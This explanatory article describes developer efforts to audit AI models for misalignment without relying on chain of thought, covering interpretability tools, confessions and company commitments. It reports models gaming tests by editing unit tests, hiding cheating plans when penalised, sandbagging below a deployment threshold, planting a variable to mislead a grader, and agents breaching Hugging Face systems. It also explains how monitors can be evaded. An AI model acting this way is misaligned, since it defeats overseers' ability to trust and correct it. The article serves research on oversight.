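# Why AI developers began calling for misalignment audits that do not rely on chain of thought

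## What is a chain of thought, and what else can an auditor examine?

A chain of thought is the text that some AI language models write before they answer a question or take an action. It often reads like working notes, with plans, checks and changes of mind, and AI developers have used it as evidence of what a model is trying to do. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's tests, the model's chain of thought was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Alignment audits investigate whether a model has goals or tendencies its developer did not intend, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concluded that they need techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. OpenAI still calls keeping the chain of thought monitorable a core goal.

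### How a model learns to write one

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers noticed some years ago that a model solves harder problems if the prompt asks it to think step by step. Developers train reasoning models to write at length before answering or acting, even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. They do this with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely.

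DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has published how it did this for its R1 models. On maths and coding problems a correct answer earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. For an early version, R1-Zero, the company gave the model no human-written reasoning to copy. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the whole reward as a set of rules that checked the answer and the format, including whether the reasoning sat between the right markers. No grader judged the content of the reasoning. DeepSeek reports that the model nonetheless picked up strategies such as verifying its own work, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) recounts. (The released R1 went through more stages, one of which also rewarded consistent use of language.)

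An outcome reward still shapes the reasoning indirectly, because passages that tend to precede right answers become more common. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes training as a search for the chains of thought that are most useful for reaching a high-reward answer. A chat model that writes out steps on request is different, because its developer has trained all of its output, including those steps, to look helpful and harmless. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) is a position paper by some forty researchers from AI companies, institutes and universities. It concludes that as long as nobody scores a reasoning model's chain of thought directly, it can contain things that a grader would punish in the final answer, including an intent to misbehave.

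### Why the text is part of the computation but not a record of it

The model produces each token in one pass through its network, which is a stack of layers. The first layer takes in the text so far. Each layer computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. Each pass adds a single token to the text, and the activations used to produce it never appear there.

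Nearly all leading models are transformers, in which information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. When the model processes a new token, each layer can use activations from earlier tokens, but only those that lower layers produced. A result computed in a high layer can therefore reach the lower layers only if the model writes it out as a token and reads it back in. This is why Korbak and colleagues call the chain of thought a form of working memory, and argue that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through it.

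What a model writes in its chain of thought also affects what it does next. An OpenAI paper, *CoT Monitoring*, gives the hypothetical example of a coding agent that can either fix a program properly or use a trick to make its tests pass. If the agent first writes "This seems hard, let me try to skip some of the unit tests", it is then more likely to use the trick than to fix the program, or in the paper's notation, *p*(hack | CoT) > *p*(genuine fix | CoT).

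Models can do short computations without writing out any steps. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, before the model began the second line, its activations already pointed to "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. When the researchers altered those activations to favour "mouse", the model changed its rhyme in roughly half the trials. The plan therefore affected the output, even though it did not appear in the text.

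Models differ in how much they can do without writing out their reasoning. The news site Transformer reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing any reasoning, maths problems that take a human expert about half an hour. The design of the network also matters. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, which loops activations through layers again before the model outputs a token, so some reasoning steps never take the form of natural language. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues said the resulting alarm was unwarranted and that the company had limited the looping.

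### Reward hacking, monitoring and auditing

A model is misaligned if it has goals or tendencies that its developer did not intend. One example is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way the designers did not have in mind. Programmers check code with unit tests, small programs that run a piece of code and compare the result with the correct one. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes training tasks in which a model received a partly finished code repository and an instruction to make all unit tests pass. The model was meant to write the missing code, but it could also edit the tests so that they passed regardless of what the code did. A grader that only counts passing tests would give both approaches the same score.

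This is not rare. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in standard coding problems to contradict the written task, so any pass meant that the model had cheated. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of these impossible tasks.

Developers look for such conduct by monitoring and by auditing. A monitor, usually another language model, continuously and automatically reads what a model does on live work and flags suspicious runs, so that the developer can block an action or pass it to a person. OpenAI applies misalignment monitoring to all the tool-using work that Astra does for outside customers. An audit is an investigation that ends in a judgement about the model itself, often before release. A monitor has to use little enough compute to run on everything, while an auditor can spend a day on one run, repeat it with changes, or examine the network's internals.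 The auditor's question is harder, though, because the judgement has to cover situations that have not come up yet.

### What each kind of evidence could show about an edited test

Suppose an auditor has a run in which the instructions told the model to leave the tests alone, and every test passed.

An auditor can start with the files the model changed. Zhong and colleagues give an example from scikit-learn, a Python library, in which one test contained a deliberately wrong assertion. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was told in capital letters not to modify the tests, but it changed "is not" to "is" and added a comment explaining why the original line could not hold. The edit proves that the model broke an instruction, whatever it wrote elsewhere, but it doesn't show why. The comment is right about Python and the original test was faulty, so the model would have made the same edit whether it tended to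 fix bad tests or to pass tests by any available means.

Other hacks are harder to spot. In another ImpossibleBench run, GPT-5 left the tests untouched and wrote an object that counts as equal to any string, which let two contradictory checks both pass. A reviewer might never find such an object in 10,000 lines of new code. An auditor can learn more by repeating the task under different conditions than by reading one file. On one set of impossible tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1% when the prompt told it to stop and report flawed tests. This suggests that clear instructions can curb the cheating, but it doesn't show how GPT-5 would respond to instructions that weren't tested.

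A chain of thought can establish a model's motive when it states the plan. In one run that OpenAI published, the model wrote that it could skip all the tests by adding a certain function, and then added it. Because written text feeds into later steps, the plan plausibly helped to cause the act. In another run, the model wrote about possible bugs in the program and trailed off with the words "or test adapted to behavior". It then replaced the test's check with a command that does nothing. OpenAI had penalised this model in training for transcripts that revealed such plans, and most readers of the transcript alone would take it for ordinary debugging. An openly stated plan is therefore strong evidence of motive, but a clean transcript is much weaker evidence of innocence, especially since experiments have shown that transcripts can omit factors that changed the answer.

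Auditors can use activations to check a clean transcript. The field that studies activations is called interpretability, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes as looking at the wiring inside a model instead of testing what the model does. An audit that uses this evidence is called an internal-state audit, or white-box audit. Developers repeatedly mention three tools for such audits in their reports.

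- A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations from labelled examples, say runs with and without tampered tests. It then gives a score to the activations of a new run. OpenAI has deployed activation classifiers, which work on the same principle, to detect cyber abuse.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a few components from a large dictionary that it has learned without labels. A person or another model then has to work out what each component stands for, usually from the texts that activate it most strongly. The dictionary can have gaps.
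- An activation verbalizer is a copy of the language model that takes in an activation *h* and writes a description of it in ordinary language. Anthropic trains it together with a second copy, the reconstructor, which has to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The verbalizer earns more reward the smaller the squared distance ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² between the original and the rebuilt version *ĥ*.

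On the edited test, a probe might give a high tampering score to a run whose transcript looks harmless, but only if someone had labeled tampering beforehand. A sparse autoencoder might reveal an active component related to concealment even if nobody had looked for one. A verbalizer might produce a sentence about getting past the grader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that something similar happened during the audit of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had to finish a task without using macros, used one anyway, and put a variable named "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to a presumed grader and treated the variable as a trick to mislead it, although the model had written nothing of the kind.

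These readings need careful interpretation because a concept can be present in a model's activations without being the reason for its action. Any model that edits a test file, for example, will have activations about tests. Verbalizers also produce false details, including quotations that appear nowhere in the text being analyzed. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's researchers read the descriptions for themes that recur across tokens, then try to confirm them by other methods. In the company's trial, auditors with verbalizers still missed a planted motive most of the time.

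Training data can explain where a habit came from. For a reasoning model, the data include the practice tasks and their graders, so the auditor of the edited test would look for tasks that rewarded tampering. OpenAI found such tasks in one training run, where the model had discovered two hacks that worked in nearly all of its training environments. The hacking rate dropped after staff patched the bugs. Finding such tasks gives the auditor a reason to expect the behaviour elsewhere, but it cannot establish what caused the behaviour in a particular run.

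Searching the training data also works better when the auditor already has an idea of what to look for. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages, and the verbalizer's output suggested that the model had taken the user for a native speaker of that language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. Anthropic warns, however, that the data responsible for misalignment could be extremely rare, or that no specific data may be responsible.

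The auditor can also ask the model to report on its own conduct. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a "confession", a separate report that the model writes after its answer. When a system message requests the report, the model lists the instructions its answer should have met, judges whether it met each one, and notes any judgment calls it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the report only for honesty, and that score does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that admits to hacking a test therefore earns a higher reward for its report without losing any reward for its answer.

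In a good confession about the edited test, the model would name the rule against changing tests, report that it broke the rule and point to the edited line. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty is the easiest way to earn this reward, because showing a hack takes less effort than defending a false story and a judge can quickly check the line. Confessions also worked in OpenAI's experiments when the model wrote no chain of thought. Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That appears to be a share of all runs, including those without misbehaviour, so the share would be higher among runs where the model misbehaved.

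A confession has a fixed form, and Barak and colleagues concede that a model may answer honestly about what the form covers but leave out what nobody knew to ask. For example, it can omit its motive. In a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability, the model had information that a score above 50% would stop its deployment. In most of the failed confessions the researchers inspected, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly give the threshold as its reason. An auditor who asked about the edited test could likewise get an accurate account of the edit without learning why the model made it.

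## What did the developers call for, and what did they commit to?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made several statements about how they check their models for misalignment, including OpenAI's call for audits that do not rely on chain of thought. In some statements the companies asked for research, and in others they described what they already do. In a few they promised something by a certain date or up to a certain limit, and these promises are the only statements outsiders can hold them to.

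### Anthropic's goal for October 2026

Anthropic made its promise more than six months before OpenAI's call, in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety goals with target dates. The company publishes the list partly to get its own departments to work together and partly because it hopes other developers will write similar ones. One goal, "Upholding Claude's Constitution", had a target date of 1 October 2026. The constitution is Anthropic's public description of the character and principles it wants Claude to have. Part of the goal concerned training data, and the rest concerned "alignment assessments", Anthropic's name for its alignment audits.

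Anthropic's archive page, *Previous goals*, preserves the full wording of the goal from 19 February 2026. The company said it would ensure that its assessments used "both interpretability and non-interpretability techniques". It would also "aim to use interpretability" in a way that "produces meaningful signal" "beyond behavioral methods alone". So Anthropic promised to use internal-state methods, but it only aimed for them to give auditors information that the model's behaviour could not. The goal doesn't mention chain of thought. It contrasted internal-state evidence with behavioural evidence in general, and Anthropic gave no sign that it was reacting to transcripts getting worse.

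Anthropic also said that, before public release, it would audit any model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report (a periodic publication on the dangers its models pose). For internal models that posed notable new risks, it would do so within "a reasonable period of time" after it started using them. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves such deployments, could allow temporary internal use before the audit was complete, and Anthropic expected this would usually happen.

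The company also planned to test the audits. Its researchers would probably build deliberately misaligned models, known as model organisms, and check whether the audits detected the misalignment. Such tests matter for any new auditing method because nobody knows in advance whether an ordinary model is misaligned.

Anthropic had "high confidence" of achieving the non-interpretability parts of the goal and "moderate confidence" about the interpretability parts. It warned that interpretability work on a new frontier model might take longer than the time available before release. An internal-state audit that finishes after release can inform work on the next model, but not the decision to release this one. When Anthropic revised the goal on 10 July, it clarified when it had to update the public constitution and did not change the wording on audits.

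### OpenAI adds activation classifiers to its monitoring

OpenAI had put more of its public effort into measuring the chain of thought. It said on its alignment blog that it had added monitorability results to the system cards of several older models, going back to o3. System cards are the technical reports that developers publish about a model's abilities, risks and safety tests. OpenAI also released datasets and code so that other developers could report the same measurements, and described the reliability of chain-of-thought monitoring as an open question for the field.

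OpenAI's monitoring practice changed in August 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Early in August, OpenAI announced that it was monitoring all tool-using work by its unreleased model Astra, and described monitors that evaluated the model's chain of thought. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), a fuller account published on 18 August, describes monitoring that starts with activation classifiers, which run at every token the model produces.

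When a classifier flags something, automated investigators examine the case, using progressively more compute. They check the tool actions, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system raising a concern. If the system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

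OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. Since 7 August, the requirement has also covered every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

By the time OpenAI called for new auditing techniques, it was already using activations in its daily safety work, though for monitoring and in a limited role. The classifiers flag activity for a closer look, and investigators then work largely from actions and text. This can catch a run whose transcript looks innocent, but it is not an audit of the model. OpenAI described the new system under the heading "Expanding chain-of-thought monitoring".

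### What OpenAI said when it released Astra

OpenAI made the call in the safety overview it published with Astra on 3 September. After reporting that the model's monitorability had fallen, the company said the results underscored the importance of developing "alignment auditing techniques beyond examining the model's chain of thought". It didn't name a technique or set a date. The word "developing" suggests that OpenAI did not think adequate techniques existed yet. One sentence earlier, the company called preserving the monitorability of the chain of thought "a core goal of the research program".

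OpenAI went further in the system card. If later models showed similar declines, it wrote, it would probably soon have "significantly reduced confidence in detecting many forms of misaligned behaviors" with its current monitoring systems. It listed the work it was doing in response:

- finding out why Astra had become better at controlling its chain of thought, and whether future training could reverse this;
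- testing defences against misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning;
- investigating alternatives to chain-of-thought monitoring, such as methods based on activations;
- looking for ways to train models that encourage monitorability without teaching them to hide things.

Only the item on activations is about replacing the transcript as a source of evidence. The work on Astra's control and on training methods is meant to keep the transcript useful. OpenAI admitted "real uncertainty" about whether these measures would preserve its confidence as models improved.

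OpenAI then made something closer to a promise, saying it remained committed to maintaining monitorability. It said this "need not be via CoT monitoring" and could also rely on activation monitoring, confessions, or a mixture of methods. It added that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it has "new ways to demonstrate alignment generalization", meaning ways to show that the good conduct a model learned in training carries over to situations that training did not cover.

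It's hard to say what this rules out, because OpenAI did not give the limit or say which measurement it applies to. The system card reports separate scores for monitors that read only the chain of thought, only the actions, or both, and Astra did worse than Sol on some of these and better on another. OpenAI also did not say whether reaching the limit would mean delaying a release, stopping a training run or something milder.

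The condition weakens the promise further. If Astra's successor wrote almost nothing revealing in its chain of thought, OpenAI could still release it and keep its promise, as long as the company had an activation monitor that it considered just as informative. That might be sensible, since what matters is whether anyone can detect the misbehaviour, whatever the source of the evidence. But OpenAI itself would judge whether the new method was good enough. It said it planned to share more about its approach "in the coming months".

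OpenAI also had to explain why it was releasing Astra despite the decline. It said the worrying results came mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, while its alignment evaluations found Astra more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. It wrote that the model's underlying alignment is the main protection against harm, and that "There is no substitute for this." But in the same section OpenAI calls monitorability a key tool for tracking how alignment carries over beyond training, so a loss of monitorability also weakens the evidence that the model is aligned. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra for deception and sabotage, did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour it found to be substantial evidence either way, partly because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

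### Pachocki's essay

Three days later OpenAI published *An Alien Mind*, an essay by its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026). He called chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether alignment methods work. He wrote that being able to check the methods is arguably even more important in practice than the methods themselves, because nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a model's training will generalise. He then reported that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

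He gave three causes. Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, which blurs the line between the output they train and the reasoning they don't. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. And they have become much smarter even when they write no reasoning.

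Pachocki wrote that the problems were "not necessarily insurmountable" and that he hoped to find ways of making the chain of thought more monitorable again. He also saw great value in combining chain-of-thought monitoring with activation monitoring, by training monitors "with direct access to network internals". His example was confessions, which is slightly surprising because a confession reaches the auditor as text. But the model writing the confession has access to its own activations, which an outside monitor reading a transcript does not.

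Pachocki's essay sets out his position as a senior person at OpenAI and contains few specific commitments. He said OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but he didn't say what would make this necessary. His firmest demands were for the whole industry. He wanted developers' voluntary safety policies to become "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", and he suggested that third-party auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. He thought no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". He also expected confidence in monitoring to become a growing bottleneck for AI progress. If he is right, developers have both commercial and safety reasons to want better audits.

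### The September guidelines on training

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* moved the discussion from release to training. The company wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use such arguments. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

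Two recommendations in the guidelines would protect the evidence that auditors already get from transcripts. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI said that automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to evade the monitors. It also said that developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress. The newspaper noted that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, and not to internal or external deployment.

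Other recommendations cover who can stop a training run. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes a review in which several senior managers, including the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, could each veto a run. The managers responsible for the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically. IT之家 reported that OpenAI had begun putting the recommendations into practice and expected to keep adjusting them.

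Most of OpenAI's list is more concrete than anything in the Astra documents. For example, whether a veto exists and whether a grader has access to the chain of thought are yes-or-no questions. But OpenAI offered the list as early guidelines and invited comment.

### Anthropic retires its goal

Anthropic's target date of 1 October passed, and on 19 October the company removed the goal, "Upholding Claude's Constitution", from its roadmap and marked it "Retired". It removed two other goals the same day, one on testing its defences against misuse and one on security research, and marked both "Completed".

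In the accompanying note, Anthropic reported mixed results. Interpretability had become "an important part of our overall alignment assessment methodology", and evidence from it appeared "in all recent system cards". The company was already using internal-state evidence by then. In February it had described its practice as fairly similar to the goal, and it had used activation verbalizers in the audit of Claude Mythos Preview. It had also tested its alignment arguments on model organisms, but "not as extensively as we had intended". Its review of a sample of training data had found nothing that existing checks had missed, so it no longer ran that review routinely.

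Anthropic did not say whether interpretability had produced "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone", the most demanding part of what it had written in February. Interpretability findings can appear in every system card and still only confirm what behavioural tests have already shown. The company had published cases that seem to meet the standard, such as the verbalizer's account of the "No_macro_used" variable, but it did not bring them together in the note to answer the question.

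Anthropic said the reason for the retirement was that it wanted to "spend more time reflecting on which goals are most effective for alignment". It promised to publish more about its thinking but gave no date. At a minimum, it said it would keep updating the public constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version. That commitment does not affect how Anthropic audits its models.

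The alignment section of the October edition of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* has no dated goal. "Consistently implementing systematic alignment audits" still appears elsewhere on the page, in a list of what Anthropic expects to have done by the time its systems can automate the work of large research teams. Anthropic considers such automation plausible as soon as early 2027. The roadmap also sets a January 2027 goal to keep complete records of AI development inside the company and use AI to search them for concerning behaviour by people or models. That would help investigators after an incident and might expose one in progress, but it is closer to monitoring than to auditing.

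Anthropic says in the roadmap that its goals may change, and that it will "strive to avoid" making them less ambitious simply because it can't carry them out. By its own account, that isn't what happened here. The interpretability part had largely become routine, the data review had turned out not to be useful, and the testing with model organisms had fallen short. Only the last looks like a failure to carry out the plan. Still, after 19 October outsiders had less information about what Anthropic would do next on internal-state audits.

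### OpenAI's proposals in November

OpenAI published four further texts in November. One of them, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November), introduced a pilot in which four outside organisations evaluate OpenAI's alignment work, safeguards and monitoring from within the company. The four are Apollo Research; METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own; Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for understanding AI systems; and Goodfire, an interpretability company. The protocols provide for a secure on-site environment, discussions with employees, dispute resolution and publication of results.

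Two days later, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases, which in September it had described as something to build towards. It said it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and that a model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. OpenAI's decisions "may be reviewed" with an internal Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

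On 22 November Pachocki published a second essay. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that he asked developers to agree on shared measures of AI progress and on the improvements in monitoring needed before crossing each threshold. Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed defining the thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. They wrote that models had become harder to monitor as they grew more capable, so the criteria for passing the first threshold "should focus on monitorability".

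This could define the limit left undefined in September. Beyond a certain capability, a developer would have to show that it can still monitor its model before going further. Altman and Brockman did not quantify either the capability or the monitorability. They presented the idea as a standard for all frontier developers, and complained that pausing training in September had come "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". They did not say that OpenAI would observe the threshold if its competitors refused.

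### How far each text binds its author

| Date in 2026 | Statement | Kind | Date or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 February | Anthropic: use interpretability in alignment assessments | Commitment | 1 October 2026; retired 19 October |
| 18 August | OpenAI: activation classifiers at the start of its monitoring | Existing practice | None |
| 3 September | OpenAI: develop audits beyond the chain of thought | Call for research | None |
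| 3 September | OpenAI: no further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" | Conditional commitment | Limit not defined |
| 6 September | Pachocki: combine transcripts with activations; mandate safety bars | Call for research and regulation | None |
| 28 September | OpenAI: safety documentation before continuing a training run | Recommendation; in use by November | None |
| 16 November | OpenAI: embedded outside assessors | Existing practice, as a pilot | None |
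| 30 November | OpenAI: make monitorability the test at the first capability threshold | Proposal to the industry | No figure |

Of these entries, only Anthropic's February goal set a deadline for internal-state auditing. The goal lapsed, but the deadline still did some good because Anthropic then owed its readers an explanation. Within three weeks of the deadline, it published one that admitted a shortfall. OpenAI's call for new auditing techniques has no deadline, so there is no date after which OpenAI would owe a similar explanation.

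OpenAI's limit on lost monitorability could become the strongest commitment because it concerns what the company will refuse to do, but currently only OpenAI can tell whether it has reached the limit. The company paused training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned follow-up to Astra, which shows that it will make real sacrifices for safety. But it described the September pause as time for safety and security work, so we can't infer from the pause how much loss of monitorability it would tolerate.

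The existing practices have the most immediate effect, and OpenAI's classifiers run regardless of outside oversight. But a company can end a practice once it sees no reason to continue, as Anthropic did with its review of training data. The embedded assessors could make such changes easier to notice if they have access to the relevant systems and can publish their findings.

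## Why had developers relied on the chain of thought?

Pachocki writes that OpenAI saw monitoring the chain of thought as a possible safety tool while it was still developing its first reasoning models. The company then made training and product decisions to keep the text usable as evidence. By mid-2025, researchers at rival companies had also publicly backed this kind of monitoring.

### Why OpenAI left the reasoning unsupervised

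The first step in the argument is that training does not push an agent to hide its plans if the grader scores only the final result *y*. A coding agent that passes its tests by editing them receives the same reward *R*(*y*) whether its chain of thought states that plan openly or hides it.

Suppose the developer adds a monitor that reads the chain of thought *c*, and changes the reward to *R*(*y*) − *λm*(*c*), where *m*(*c*) is 1 if the monitor flags the transcript and 0 otherwise. The attempt with the hidden plan now receives *λ* more reward than the open one. The agent could also avoid the penalty by not cheating, which is what the developer wants, but the penalty does not distinguish this from successfully hiding the cheating. When OpenAI tried such a penalty, it got some good conduct and some concealment.

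OpenAI bet on scaling up the first kind of training and avoiding the second. Pachocki cautions that a model may never write down a bad tendency that it can act on without written reasoning. Developers can still watch the extra ability that the model gains by reasoning in text. He calls the idea "appealingly scalable" because much of a reasoning model's capability comes from that text.

Relying on the chain of thought also affected what customers could see. When OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it showed users a model-written summary and kept the original text hidden. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explained that a hidden chain of thought could let the company "read the mind" of a model, assuming the text was faithful and legible. For this to work, the company could not train the text to comply with its policies or to please users. OpenAI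 didn't want users to see reasoning that might be unaligned, so it hid the text rather than train it in these ways.

OpenAI also had a commercial motive for hiding the reasoning. Competitors can train a model on the outputs of a better one, a practice known as distillation, and visible reasoning is good material for it. In 2024 OpenAI listed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring as factors in the decision, without ranking them. Two years later Pachocki wrote that the company hid the text mainly to protect it from supervision pressure in the long term, and that preventing distillation was a secondary reason. Pachocki has a stake in the matter, and the decision itself can't confirm this ranking because both motives favoured hiding the text. The 2024 explanation is mostly about monitoring, though.

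Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, found it frustrating that developers who built on o1 had to pay for reasoning tokens they couldn't read. Outside researchers also needed OpenAI's cooperation to examine the reasoning.

### What the transcripts were good for

According to *CoT Monitoring*, the only general strategy against reward hacking before reasoning models was for people to check agents' work by hand. In March 2025 OpenAI reported an automated method. It gave GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, a simple prompt and had it read the work of a frontier reasoning model during training. One version of the monitor received only the agent's actions, and another also received its chain of thought. The second caught many hacks that the first missed, and the reverse almost never happened.

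OpenAI expected the gap to widen as agents' work became more complex, since a plan in plain English stays easy to read even when the code doesn't. The result also mattered because a weaker model had usefully supervised a stronger one, as people will need to do if AI systems become more capable than they are. OpenAI suggested that chain-of-thought monitoring might be one of the few tools for overseeing superhuman models.

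Transcripts proved useful outside training as well. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, investigated the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, said that a lack of transcripts "would have greatly undermined our investigation", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’*

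### Who signed the statement of July 2025

The paper by Korbak and colleagues turned this practice into a shared position. Of its 41 authors, eleven worked at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI, five at Anthropic, six at the UK's AI Security Institute, and two each at Apollo Research and Redwood Research. The others included Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and researchers from METR, Meta, Amazon, Scale AI, the Center for AI Safety and several smaller organisations. Pachocki and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind were also authors.

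Four more experts endorsed the paper: Samuel Bowman of Anthropic, Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, John Schulman of Thinking Machines and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. The authors signed as individuals, so the paper did not commit their employers. Still, it is unusual for senior researchers at three competing laboratories to agree in print on how developers should build and test models.

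They expected a chain of thought to be informative for two reasons. Models need to write out their reasoning to complete hard enough tasks, and they often do so on easier tasks anyway. They called the tendency on easier tasks "not generally robust", but thought it could still expose misbehaviour that nobody would otherwise notice. They cited models that had written "Let's sabotage", or that had written that they were transferring money because a website had instructed them to. They admitted that nobody knew how much of this success depended on models needing to write out their reasoning, and how much on their tendency to do it anyway. The difference matters because a model could stop writing out reasoning it doesn't need to write and still be just as capable.

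In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) described all this as luck. He said that ten years earlier, researchers had expected AI agents to reason in high-dimensional vector spaces, where an overseer could have judged them only by their behaviour.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case for relying on monitoring to catch the worst misbehaviour needs five premises. The paper doesn't number them, but it discusses them all:

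1. The most dangerous things an AI system could do require long chains of reasoning.
2. The model has to write long chains of reasoning down.
3. A person or a monitor can understand what it writes.
4. The model doesn't leave the incriminating part out.
5. Training doesn't teach it to leave that part out.

**Dangerous acts need long reasoning.** Korbak and colleagues had in mind acts that take planning and care to avoid detection, such as a sophisticated cyberattack or a model copying itself out of its developer's systems unnoticed. But they called it an open question whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, and they expected exceptions to become more common as people trusted AI systems with high-stakes tasks. For example, an agent that controls a hospital's records could do great damage with one short command.

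This premise has become weaker, since models can now do much more without writing anything. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) had already argued that before a safety case can rest on monitoring, developers have to measure which dangerous capabilities a model has without its chain of thought and establish that these are not enough to cause a catastrophe.

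A transformer has to write down long reasoning because it has a fixed number of layers, probably around 100 in current frontier models according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*. Korbak and colleagues warned that new architectures could remove this need by letting a model continue reasoning in its activations, perhaps without putting any of its thoughts into words.

Astra's recurrent depth, which loops activations through some layers again, is a move in this direction. For example, a hypothetical 100-layer network that runs one 20-layer block four times goes through 100 + 3 × 20 = 160 layers before it produces a token. A sufficiently long chain of reasoning still has to pass through the text, but the threshold is now 160 steps instead of 100. The premise therefore weakens with each additional loop, but it fails only if a model can loop without limit.

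OpenAI has not published how many loops Astra uses, so outsiders can't tell how far the premise still holds. Pachocki said monitoring might get harder, but for reasons that didn't depend on the architecture. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, reported that several experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent it set. Studies have found that looped networks can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, which gives every developer a reason to copy the method and take it further.

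Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had helped write the statement, had meanwhile joined OpenAI. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, the company dismissed the three around the start of October 2026, and they had earlier raised concerns about whether its models would stay legible. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with their safety concerns. They dispute its account.

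**People can understand the text.** Korbak and colleagues thought models were unlikely by default to give words private meanings, because models first learn from enormous amounts of human writing and tend to keep using language as people do. They warned that this tendency could fade when training rewards only correct outcomes, since nothing then rewards clear English. Older experiments had shown models drifting away from it.

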